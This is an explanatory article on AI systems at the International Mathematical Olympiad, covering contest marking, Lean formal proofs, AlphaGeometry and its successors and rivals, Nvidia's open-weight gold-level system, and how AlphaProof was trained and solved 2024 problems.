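# AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad: from formal search systems in 2024 to natural-language gold in 2025

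## The Olympiad as a test of mathematical AI

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students try to prove six hard mathematical statements. It began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries, and 117 took part in 2026. AI researchers use it as a benchmark. Two Google DeepMind systems came one point short of a gold-medal score in 2024, language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold in 2025, and several systems earned full marks in 2026.

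### The contest and its marks

Each country sends up to six contestants, all under 20, who work alone. On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (roughly, counting and arranging things), geometry and number theory. They require only school mathematics but are very hard. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?*, only a few of the 600 or so students solve all six problems, and in some years nobody does. Problems 1 and 4 are meant to be the easiest, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 6.

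Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, for a maximum of 42 across six problems. Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations*, the contestant's team leaders and a group of coordinators assess the script separately, using a marking scheme fixed before the exam, and then meet to agree on a score. A complete proof earns 7. Partial progress can earn credit, but markers award it sparingly. In the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), for example, 21 of the UK team's 36 marks were sevens, 13 were zeros or ones, and the other two were a 6 and a 3.

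The Jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair, sets the gold threshold only after the exam has been marked. About half the contestants get a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve should get gold. In practice many contestants tie on the same score, and the Jury has to include or exclude the whole group. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that shortlisted the 2024 problems, reviews these decisions year by year in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026). Myers explains that since 2015 the Jury has voted on charts of medal numbers with the scores hidden, to make it harder for leaders to vote for their own students. For 2024, Myers compares the Jury's choice of 58 golds, which set the threshold at 29 points, with an alternative of 46, which would have set it higher.

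The gold cut-off matters for AI because the systems scored at or just below it. Each problem is worth 7 points. In 2024 Google DeepMind's two systems together solved four problems perfectly, and their 28 points earned a silver-level score, one point short of gold. In 2025 the OpenAI and Google models each solved five perfectly and scored 35, exactly the gold cut-off, so losing one point would have meant silver. By the cut-offs in the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*, 28 points would have won gold in seven of the 26 contests from 2000 to 2025, including 2021, when the cut-off was 24. A score of 35 has been enough every year since 1996.

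The step from "silver" to "gold" was one more solved problem, on a different year's exam. Partial credit can also make the difference between the two medals. In 2026, when the gold threshold was back at 29, one UK contestant won gold with four perfect solutions, a zero, and a single point on Problem 6. The number of problems solved is arguably a better measure of a system than its medal, though it also depends on how hard that year's problems were.

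### What a score measures

The contest has a few properties that most AI benchmarks lack, and the main one is that the problems are new. The regulations require proposals that no other competition has used, and everyone who has seen the paper must keep it secret until the exam is over. Older test sets of mathematics problems have sat on the internet for years, often with solutions, which makes it hard to tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. (The protection expires quickly. A model trained in 2026 may well have read solutions to the 2025 paper.)

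The contest also asks for proofs. Many benchmarks check only a final number because a computer can do that easily, but a right number can come from bad reasoning. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) presents a way to expose this. It starts with an olympiad-style problem, such as finding a certain length in a triangle with given sides, and adds a short program that computes the correct answer for other side lengths, so it can generate as many variants as needed. Some variants systematically misled strong models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini-Pro. A marker who reads a full proof has a better chance of catching the faulty step without needing variants.

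The Olympiad also allows a comparison with people, because hundreds of very good students sit the same paper under the same marking scheme. The comparison is loose, since the students work with pens, rulers and compasses, while a company can use as much hardware as it will pay for.

The Olympiad leaves out most of what a research mathematician does. Contestants are given problems that are known to have answers a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, and may spend months on a statement that turns out to be false. When Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI and others hailed the 2025 results as a "moon landing moment", a mathematician replied in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. On whether AI would replace professionals, the mathematician said, "I'm still waiting for the proof." Other mathematicians have since built First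 Proof, a test aimed at research itself. In its second batch, Scientific American reported in 2026, the best model got six or seven of ten research-level questions basically right, a result that Olympiad scores could not have predicted.

Six problems a year is also a tiny sample. One unlucky combinatorics problem costs a system a sixth of its marks.

### Proofs in prose and proofs in Lean

Contestants write natural-language proofs, that is, ordinary mathematical prose. Here is a very easy one.

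*Theorem.* The sum of two even integers is even. *Proof.* The integers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are integers. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is even.

A person has to read this and decide whether it is right. A formal proof expresses the same argument in a programming language whose every step a computer can check. The language that matters most here is Lean, which is both a language and a proof checker:

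```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Int)
    (hm : ∃ a : Int, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b : Int, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c : Int, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if m and n are each twice some integer, then so is m + n (the symbol ∃ means "there exists"). The two lines with `obtain` give the names a and b to the integers that exist by assumption. The last line uses a + b as the integer c, and `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple integer arithmetic, proves that m + n equals 2(a + b). A small core program called the kernel then checks the finished proof. If the last line used a instead of a + b, Lean would reject it because the equation would no longer follow.

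Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) presents the choice between formal language and prose as a trade-off. A computer can verify a formal proof, whereas a language model writing prose can produce plausible but wrong steps. But people have written far more mathematics in prose than in the formal language Lean, so a model that learns from prose has much more training data.

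Lean cannot catch a mistake in the problem statement itself. It checks a proof against the formal statement somebody typed, which may differ from what the Olympiad asked. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a careless translator can turn a hard problem into an easy or a false one. *The formal-imo benchmark*, Google's collection of Olympiad statements in Lean, warns that the online English copies it drew on frequently contradict each other. Automatic translation from prose into a formal language is called autoformalization, and it is worth asking of every formal result whether a person or a machine translated the problem.

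### Learning, searching and checking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earned a reward. In mathematics the tasks are problems, and the reward depends on whether the proof is right. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, the Lean-based half of its 2024 pair, on proofs that AlphaProof had found and Lean had accepted. Nvidia's researchers did something similar without Lean for a system that competed officially in 2026, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026). They started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), and had another language model judge its prose proofs. For each problem the model writes 16 proofs, and training favours the ones that score higher than the others. The model can't learn from a problem this way if all 16 proofs succeed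 or all 16 fail, so the researchers kept only the 9,597 problems that it could solve in one, two or three of four attempts.

Test-time compute is computation used while solving a problem, rather than during training. The simplest way to use it is to let a model write a longer chain of reasoning. Another is to use a scaffold, a fixed procedure that calls the model many times. Nvidia's scaffold began each problem with 384 attempts, 16 for each combination of three versions of the model and eight prompts. The prompts gave different suggestions, such as starting from lemmas or looking for counterexamples. If no attempt passed the system's checks, it took up to 16 of the best, attached criticisms, and asked for 192 revisions, for up to eight rounds in all. The whole competition run used about 4,800 GPU-hours.

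More search helps, though unevenly. The four proofs that earned full marks had all passed the system's final selection within 76 minutes. The other two followed within 100 minutes and earned a point each, which lifted the total from 28 to 30, past the gold-medal cutoff of 29. The rest of the four and a half hours added nothing to the score. The researchers let the search continue past the deadline, and after nearly eight and a half hours it produced a better attempt at Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave this attempt 4 points out of 7, while the official graders had given the submitted version 1. In their development experiments, Moshkov and colleagues also found that doubling the attempts from one version of the model gained little, while adding a second version solved problems that the first could not.

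These systems need a verifier to judge proofs during training or solving. Lean is one such verifier. It either accepts or rejects a proof, and its acceptance can be trusted if the formal statement of the problem is correct. A system that writes proofs in prose has to use a trained model as its verifier, and that model can be wrong. To reduce this risk, Nvidia collected 16 separate judgments of each proof and accepted it only if all 16 called it complete and correct. If each judgment had an independent 50% chance of passing a particular flawed proof, all 16 would pass it about once in 65,000 cases (2^16 = 65,536).

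At the end of the contest, the system's verifiers put its total at about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The difference came from Problems 3 and 6, for which the verifiers awarded about four points and the graders two. A separate jury of models later graded the proofs and was too generous on the same two problems. The researchers conclude that the judges share a blind spot, so their errors are not independent and extra votes will not correct them. The two-point error is small, but with a gold threshold of 31 it would have been the difference between silver and gold.

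### The IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize

Before any system came close to gold, two groups had set out what should count as success. The IMO Grand Challenge asked for an AI that could win a gold medal. To avoid disputes about marking, its organisers decided that the AI would receive each problem as a Lean statement and have to return a Lean proof that the kernel can check within ten minutes, with no partial credit. Like the contestants, the AI has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems. It may use any amount of hardware but may not query the internet. Its makers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest, and others must be able to reproduce the result.

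Without partial credit, every score is a multiple of seven, so a threshold of 29 requires 35 points. Nvidia's 30 points in 2026 (four perfect solutions and two single points) would have counted as 28 under this rule.

The organisers called these rules a preliminary proposal, and the best-known results fall outside them. AlphaProof worked in Lean but took up to three days on some problems. The 2025 models from OpenAI and Google wrote their answers in prose. OpenAI could have used Lean. Noam Brown, a researcher there, wrote that the IMO had invited the company to a formal version of the 2025 contest, but that it declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language. The programmer Simon Willison collected Brown's remarks on a blog.

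The AIMO Prize (for Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) set nearly the opposite rule on format. XTX Markets, a trading firm, launched it in November 2023 with a fund of $10 million. The fund includes a $5 million grand prize for what the Oxford Mathematical Institute called "the first publicly-shared AI model" capable of an IMO gold medal. Under the prize's initial design principles, a model must take problems in the form that human contestants see and write solutions that an expert panel can grade by the usual Olympiad criteria. Both schemes require openness, and AIMO entrants must follow a public sharing protocol to be eligible for any money.

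The rest of the fund goes to progress prizes, which the organisers run on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. These are easier to mark than an Olympiad because entrants' models submit only final answers, not proofs. The third round had 50 problems. A December 2025 thread on the Lean community's chat, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), listed prizes of $270,000 for first place and about $1.59 million for reaching 47 out of 50. Štefánik and colleagues report that more than 4,000 teams entered. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), a July notice from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), puts the year's awards at over $2.5 million and mentions no award of the grand prize.

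It is unclear whether anyone has now earned the $5 million. Nvidia's system is open-weight, writes readable prose, and scored above the gold threshold with official IMO graders. But the design principles tie the grand prize to a competition that AIMO itself approves, so a gold-level score at the Olympiad does not automatically win it. The prize's terms also matter to some bettors, because one 2026 prediction market, Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, resolves according to whether the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize shows a winner.

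## AlphaGeometry: symbolic deduction with suggested constructions

AlphaGeometry is a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in plane geometry. Its symbolic engine applies fixed rules to the given facts to derive all the facts it can. When the engine stalls, a small language model suggests points to add to the diagram. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the system on past Olympiad problems in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. Its successor, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the only geometry problem at the 2024 Olympiad.

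### Deduce, add a point, deduce again

Geometry proofs often depend on drawing something that the problem does not mention. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Somebody first has to write the problem in AlphaGeometry's own formal language, which is far narrower than Lean. The translation names the triangle, adds the condition AB = AC, and ends with the goal, which is the keyword `eqangle` followed by the points that define the two angles. The system then works like this:

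1. The engine derives every fact it can from AB = AC. The goal is not among them.
2. The language model reads the problem and proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again, now also knowing that BD = DC and that D lies on BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and their angles at B and C are equal.

If the engine had stalled again, the model would have proposed another point, and so on for up to 16 rounds. AlphaGeometry's proof of Problem 3 from 2015, one of the hardest it solved, uses three added points.

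The engine alternates between applying geometric rules and doing algebra. The rules have the form "if X, then Y", such as "if A, B, C and D lie on a circle, then certain angles between the lines joining them are equal". The algebra does what contestants call angle chasing. The engine writes each equality as a linear equation and solves the system by Gaussian elimination, the usual method for simultaneous equations. For example, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it deduces that b = d, because both equal half of a + c. It handles ratios of lengths the same way by taking logarithms, which turn AB/CD = EF/GH into log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The engine uses new facts from each step in the other until neither step produces any more, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

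None of these rules can create a point. One could add infinitely many points to a diagram, but almost all of them would be useless, so choosing which to add is the hard part of the search. AlphaGeometry therefore tries many suggestions from its language model. It keeps up to 512 partial sequences of constructions, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and samples 32 continuations of each, which gives the engine up to 16,384 candidates to try per round. Trinh and colleagues used a pool of 10,000 CPU workers for this, shared across all their test problems.

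A bad suggestion wastes computing time but cannot make a proof wrong, because every deduction comes from the engine. (The engine could still have a bug, and it turned out to have at least one.)

### A hundred million invented theorems

The model has 151 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and it learned from no human proofs at all. Very few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check. Trinh and colleagues used the engine to make their own:

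1. A program draws a random diagram by chaining simple constructions, such as taking a midpoint or the centre of a circle. It drew nearly a billion of these.
2. The engine derives every fact it can about the diagram.
3. For each fact, a procedure called traceback works backwards to find a minimal set of starting conditions and deductions behind it. These conditions and the fact make a problem, and the deductions are its proof.
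4. Some points appear in the proof although nobody needs them to state the problem. The program moves these points out of the problem and into the proof.

The last step teaches the model to make constructions. In one example, the engine proves that line HA is perpendicular to BC, and the proof uses two points, D and E, that are not needed to draw either line. The training example leaves D and E out of the problem, so the model has to learn to add them.

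The process ran on 100,000 CPU workers for 72 hours and produced about 500 million proofs. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which nine million included at least one added construction. Trinh and colleagues trained the model on all 100 million and then again on just the nine million. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 test problems with both training stages, 23 without the second, and 21 without the first. A model seems to suggest better points if it has also learned what the engine can do unaided.

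### The test of January 2024

The test set has 30 problems from the Olympiads of 2000 to 2022, none of which appeared in the synthetic data. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of them, and its engine solved 14 without the language model. The previous best method, an algebraic procedure from the 1970s called Wu's method, solved 10. GPT-4, writing complete proofs in prose, solved none.

That put AlphaGeometry just below the average gold medallist and well above the average contestant. According to *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of the 30 problems, the average silver medallist 22.9, and the average contestant 15.2. These figures include partial credit, so 4 points out of 7 count as 0.57 of a problem. AlphaGeometry received no partial credit, but its problems were translated for it in advance.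 Trinh and colleagues also gave its proofs of the 2000 and 2015 problems to the coach of the US team, who recommended full marks.

The test's main weakness is its choice of problems. Trinh and colleagues could use only problems that their language could express, which excluded a quarter of the Olympiad's geometry, not counting geometric problems that are really combinatorics. AlphaGeometry's success rate on all the geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 was 54%, well below the 83% (25 out of 30) it scored on the test.

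### What AlphaGeometry 2 changed

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests the system on 45 Olympiad problems, some of them split in two to make 50 formal ones. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 (84%), up from 27 (54%) for the original AlphaGeometry. An average gold medallist would have solved 40.9.

Much of AlphaGeometry 2's gain came from a more expressive formal language. It can express problems about moving points ("as X moves along this line, Z stays on a fixed circle"), linear equations between angles or lengths, and points that must satisfy three or more conditions at once. These additions raised the share of problems the system could state from 66% to 88%. Of the 15 additional problems it solved, only five belong to the original set of 30, and nearly all the others were problems the old language could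 not express.

The engine also became much faster. On 25 Olympiad problems that neither version can solve alone, the average time to derive every reachable fact fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. The speedup came partly from rewriting the core in C++, a faster programming language, and partly from better algorithms. For example, to find similar triangles, the old engine tried combinations of points, while the new one computes a code for each triangle's shape and looks for repeated codes.

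The new engine can also handle two names for the same point, which allows a trick that olympiad contestants use. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to show that X lies on a certain circle. If this is hard to prove directly, the language model can add a point X′ where line a meets the circle, and the engine can try to prove that X′ lies on b. If it succeeds, X and X′ both lie on both lines, so they are the same point, and X is on the circle. The old engine could not do this because it treated all points as distinct.

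The language model is also new. It is based on Google's Gemini and trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems, half of which need an added construction, compared with 9% before. Besides the problem, its input now lists the facts that the engine has already derived, the further facts that would follow if the goal were true, and other facts that appear true when measured in the diagram.

AlphaGeometry 2 runs several searches at once, with different models and settings. Some try long chains of constructions and keep few candidates, while others keep many candidates but stop sooner. When an attempt fails, the search saves whatever it has proved about the original diagram to a database shared with the other searches. Proving a fact about the original points may require an extra point, but once one search has found that point, the others can use the fact without finding the point themselves.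 The system solved 38 of the 50 problems with a single search and 42 with the combined searches.

### Problem 4 in 2024

The 2024 problem starts with a triangle ABC in which AB < AC < BC. Its incentre I is the centre of the circle that touches all three sides. X is the point on BC, other than C, for which the line through X parallel to AC touches this circle. Y is the point on BC, other than B, for which the line through Y parallel to AB also touches this circle. Line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

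The angle KIL is difficult to work with because midpoints and incentres are not closely related. Chervonyi and colleagues note that a contestant would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers, but AlphaGeometry 2 has neither. Instead, it added one point, E, on the line BI with ∠AEB = 90°.

E is useful because it gives the midpoint L a job. In a right-angled triangle, the midpoint of the longest side is equally far from all three corners, so LA = LE. Triangle ALE therefore has two equal sides, and the angle between them turns out to equal the angle at B. Triangle IPC has the same shape. Its sides PI and PC are equal, which is a standard fact about incentres, and the angle between them is ∠APC, which equals ∠ABC because both stand on the same arc. Written out by hand, the rest of a proof can go as follows:

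1. Since ALE and IPC are similar, AL/PC = AE/IC.
2. The angles at C and X between BC and the two parallel tangents add up to 180°. CI and XI cut these angles in half, so ∠CIX = 90°. Triangles AEI and CIX then both have a right angle and an angle equal to half of ∠ACB, so they are similar, and AE/IC = AI/CX.
3. Together these give AL/PC = AI/CX. The angles LAI and PCX are both half of ∠BAC, so triangles ALI and CPX are similar, and ∠AIL = ∠CXP.
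4. A similar argument, which uses the fact that triangles ABE and YBI are similar, gives ∠AIK = ∠BYP.
5. Adding the two, ∠KIL = ∠CXP + ∠BYP. These are two of the angles of triangle PXY, and the third is ∠YPX, so ∠KIL + ∠YPX = 180°.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem 19 seconds after receiving its formalization. That time does not include the work of the people who formalized the problem by hand. Myers gave the proof all seven points. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who also marked the 2024 solutions, called it "very impressive" that a program could find such a non-obvious construction.

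### How much the neural network contributes

In the January 2024 results, adding the language model raised the number of problems the engine solved from 14 to 25, which suggests that the model contributes a lot. Trinh and colleagues also tested the same engine with other sources of suggestions. GPT-4's suggestions raised the total to only 15. Hand-written rules for adding points, the best alternative, raised it to 18, seven fewer than with the trained model.

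In April 2024, Sinha and colleagues narrowed the gap considerably by rerunning Wu's method, which writes the whole problem as polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points and checks algebraically whether the conclusion follows. They translated the problems by hand for an existing program and solved 15 of the 30, up from the ten reported earlier, even though the program could not represent four of the 30. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds each on a laptop. Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 21, with no neural network and a limit of five minutes per problem. AlphaGeometry had failed on two of the 15, so combining Wu's method with the full AlphaGeometry system solved 27. However, proofs by Wu's method are hard for people to read, and an Olympiad marker might not welcome one.

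*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) poses a more direct challenge by keeping AlphaGeometry's loop but replacing the language model with simple rules. Its system, HAGeo, computes coordinates for the diagram and looks for points with a special property, such as a midpoint that also lies on a circle or a point where three lines meet. It picks up to six such points at random, runs the engine, and tries again if that fails, up to 4,096 times. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems within an hour and a half on a 64-core machine with no GPU. It also solved the 2024 geometry problem that impressed Gowers in under 20 seconds, without a neural network.

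Adding points at random solved 25 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry. Duan and colleagues had also made the engine about 20 times faster, which lets a program try many more bad guesses. They also found that AlphaGeometry's proof of Problem 1 from 2020 assumes without proof that three points lie on a line, which reduces its score to 24. A custom engine like this one gives less assurance that a proof is correct than Lean's small kernel does.

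Duan and colleagues also collected 409 olympiad-level problems, on average harder than the original 30. HAGeo solved 263 of them with 2,048 attempts per problem, adding random points solved 204, and AlphaGeometry solved 177. AlphaGeometry was at a disadvantage because it kept 16 candidate sequences per round instead of 512, to fit the time limit on one machine, and still used its old, slow engine.

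Holding the engine fixed is a fairer way to isolate the model's contribution. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a new engine that solves 16 of the 30 problems alone. It solved 17 with suggestions from either of two general-purpose models, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 22 with suggestions from a model trained on 100,000 synthetic examples. Training matters here, although Li and colleagues did not try random points or HAGeo's rules with their engine.

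| System | Neural network | Solved, of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | no | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| The same engine with hand-written rules | no | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| The same engine with Wu's method | no | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Euclid-Omni | yes | 22 | Li and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | yes | 25 (24 without the faulty proof) | Trinh and colleagues |
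| Faster engine with random points | no | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo | no | 28 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry 2, one search | yes | 28 | Chervonyi and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry 2, all searches | yes | 30 | Chervonyi and colleagues |

So the jump from 14 to 25 mostly shows that adding points helps, whatever their source. A trained model is a good source, but on these 30 problems a fast engine with some sensible rules does about as well. The results for AlphaGeometry 2 support this. In its larger test of 50 problems, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 26 that needed an added construction. When Chervonyi and colleagues allowed a model only its most probable output, it solved two of those 26. With 32 samples and no further search, it solved nine. Individual suggestions are usually not useful, and the system works because it can check so many of them.

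The neural part may matter more on harder problems. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes InternGeometry, a system that gives a language model a larger role. The model reasons in prose, proposes intermediate claims as well as new points, and reads the engine's response before its next move, for up to 200 steps. Given 256 attempts at each problem, InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50, including two that AlphaGeometry 2 could not solve (Problem 6 from 2018 and Problem 6 from 2023). It did significantly worse when it was allowed only to add points. It needed just 13,000 training examples, though it started from a 32-billion-parameter model that could already reason about mathematics. HAGeo has no published score on the full set of 50, so it is unclear how well simple rules would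 do on it.

### Why the method stayed in geometry

Trinh and colleagues hoped to apply their method to other subjects, and listed four things each would need: a formal description of its objects, a way to generate random starting conditions, a symbolic engine, and a traceback procedure. Geometry is unusually well suited to all four. A random diagram nearly always contains some non-obvious facts. AlphaGeometry's original language has only nine basic kinds of statement, such as "these segments are equal" or "these four points lie on a circle", so with a few dozen points the engine can derive everything its rules allow and stop.

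The rest of the Olympiad has no obvious equivalent. A number theory problem may concern all integers at once, and its proof may need induction or a newly defined function. There is no short list of statement types to run through. Combinatorics is even harder to handle this way, because each problem tends to have its own objects, such as a game on a board or a way of seating guests. Trinh and colleagues noted that formal descriptions of combinatorics were still very immature, and that each new engine would take deep expertise in its subject. Moshkov and colleagues make the related point that both systems in DeepMind's 2024 pair could scale up only because they had a reliable symbolic checker to generate training data and guide the search.

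Chervonyi and colleagues cite two later systems that apply the same general idea to olympiad inequalities, combining a language model with symbolic tools. These systems needed their own tools, however, and AlphaGeometry 2 cannot handle even geometric inequalities. An appendix to its paper lists several pages of rules that the engine would need for them, none of which it has. AlphaGeometry 2 also cannot handle problems with a variable number of points.

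The experiments also suggested that the special language might not be necessary. Chervonyi and colleagues translated all their training data into English, and a model trained on the translation solved as many Olympiad problems as the original. When they asked their models for full proofs without the engine, none was complete, but most of the individual steps were valid or at least not demonstrably wrong. They concluded that language models might eventually manage without tools like the engine, once the models were faster and stopped making things up.

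AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry, so it could earn at most seven points in 2024. The rest of DeepMind's score came from AlphaProof, which uses Lean, a language that can at least state problems from any part of the exam.

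## AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof earned 21 of the 28 points that Google DeepMind's two systems scored in 2024. It writes proofs in Lean and learned mostly by trial and error, with Lean checking every attempt. The method comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

Mathematics is harder to learn this way than chess. A chess program can start every practice game from the same position, but a prover needs a supply of theorems to practise on. A chess position also usually allows a few dozen legal moves, while the next line of a proof could be almost anything.

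The details of AlphaProof came out slowly. Google DeepMind gave only an outline in July 2024. Wieser (2024) started an online discussion among Lean users, *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, where members of the team answered some questions. In the same thread, Jason Rute, who works on AI theorem proving, later summarized a talk by David Silver, one of the project's advisers. In *Talk on AlphaProof*, Douglas (2025) then pointed to a talk by Thomas Hubert, one of the lead developers.

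### From prose problems to Lean statements

To create training problems for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary prose into Lean. According to Rute's summary, the model translated each problem in many different ways. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, puts the number of Lean statements at 80 million. The statements had no proofs, so AlphaProof had to find them itself.

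Automatic translation into Lean often introduces errors, but these hardly matter for training because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. Suppose a problem says that the sum of two odd integers is even, and the translator writes "odd" instead of "even". The resulting Lean statement is well-formed but false, and AlphaProof can still earn a reward by disproving it. Nobody therefore had to check the 80 million translations.

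### Proof steps as moves

A Lean proof is a series of instructions called tactics, such as `obtain` and `omega` in the proof about even integers above. After each tactic, Lean reports the new state of the proof, which consists of the facts available and the goals that remain. AlphaProof treats proving as a game in which each state is a position, each tactic is a move, and the player wins when no goals remain.

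As in AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves and a tree search looks ahead. The search tries some of the suggested tactics, gets the resulting states from Lean, and continues from the ones that look most promising. If a branch disappoints, it can go back and try another. No search can try every possible tactic, so the quality of the suggestions matters a great deal. (Rute guessed that AlphaProof used a variant of AlphaZero that samples a limited number of moves, as DeepMind had done in AlphaTensor, its system for finding faster ways to multiply matrices.)

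The search also has to handle proofs that split into parts. Induction, for example, requires the prover to show that a statement holds for 0 and that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1. The prover has to finish both parts. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's 2025 notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser of the AlphaProof team, explains that the search rates a position with several parts by its hardest part. If one part looks trivial and the other nearly hopeless, the search rates the whole position as nearly hopeless.

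According to the same notes, the network was a fairly small model that DeepMind first trained on mathematics and code, without the usual mass of web text. It then learned from about 200,000 human-written proofs in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics. Without this initial training, there would presumably have been almost no finished proofs to reward.

DeepMind then trained the network by reinforcement learning. Whenever the search found a proof or disproof that Lean accepted, training made the network more likely to suggest the steps in it. Better suggestions let the search solve harder problems, which supplied new proofs to learn from. DeepMind kept the searches short at first and lengthened them gradually, to avoid wasting computing time on problems that were still too hard. The training covered millions of problems and ran for weeks before the contest.

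Outsiders found it hard to tell how much the tree search contributed. Stanislas Polu, who had worked on earlier provers, bet that a simpler method would do as well, in which the model writes many proofs, is retrained on the ones that Lean accepts, and repeats the process. Polu had tried hard to get a benefit from tree search and was never convinced that it helped. Rute replied that tree search also helps a model learn, since it shows which intermediate states were worth reaching, and that an earlier prover from Meta had learned much faster with it than with the simpler method.

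### Training during the contest

AlphaProof kept training after DeepMind received the exam, which was the system's most unusual feature. If it couldn't solve a problem, a language model generated variations of it, and AlphaProof ran its full training loop on them, trying to prove or disprove each one and learning from its successes. It then returned to the original problem with the updated network. It did this separately for each problem.

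A stuck student does something similar by trying an easier case. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind gave examples such as proving a statement only for even numbers or only for numbers below some limit. *AlphaProof Paper* mentions thousands of variations per problem.

The variations also help because AlphaProof has no successes to learn from on a problem it can't solve, but some of the thousands of related problems are likely to be just within its reach. This extra training is probably also why AlphaProof needed days rather than hours, although the announcement does not break down the time.

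### Questions that ask for a value

Lean can check a proof of a statement, but many Olympiad problems ask a question. Problem 1 in 2024 asked for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n. (⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer.) In Lean the problem looks roughly like this:

```lean
theorem problem_one :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
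      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊(i : ℝ) * α⌋} = _ := by
  sorry
```

The left-hand side describes the set of numbers that satisfy the condition. The underscore is a blank for the answer, and `sorry` stands for the missing proof. A user asked whether AlphaProof had received something of this form, and Wieser said it had, with some safeguards to ensure that the answer was the right kind of object.

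Gemini proposed the answers. For Problem 1, the correct answer is "all even integers". The guess "all integers" fails for α = 1 and n = 2, since 1 + 2 = 3 is odd. "Only 0" fails because α = 2 also works, as 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1) is always a multiple of n. Gowers explained on Twitter that the system generated several hundred guesses, many of them equivalent, and eliminated most with simple counterexamples. It then tried to prove or disprove each candidate on a shortlist.

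All three problems that AlphaProof solved required an answer as well as a proof. The published Lean proof of Problem 6 includes the answer, 2, in the theorem statement, which confused some readers at first because it looked as if people had supplied it. No one had given AlphaProof the answer, and Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, wrote in the thread that he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if someone had.

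Still, guessing the answers was probably the easy part of these problems. The answer to Problem 2 is the single pair (1, 1), which anyone would try first. Where the answer is 2, a list of several hundred guesses for a small whole number would almost certainly include it. A student can't work through several hundred candidates in an afternoon, and has to understand the problem well enough to choose one or two.

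### The score and its conditions

Google DeepMind received the problems from the organisers. Gowers and Myers marked its four solutions by the Olympiad's rules and gave each full marks.

| Problem | Subject | Students who solved it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | algebra | most | 7 points, AlphaProof |
| 2 | number theory | about a third | 7 points, AlphaProof |
| 3 | combinatorics | 8 of 609 | unsolved |
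| 4 | geometry | most | 7 points, AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | combinatorics | about a third | unsolved |
| 6 | algebra | 5 of 609 | 7 points, AlphaProof |

AlphaProof's three solutions included Problem 6, the hardest on the paper.

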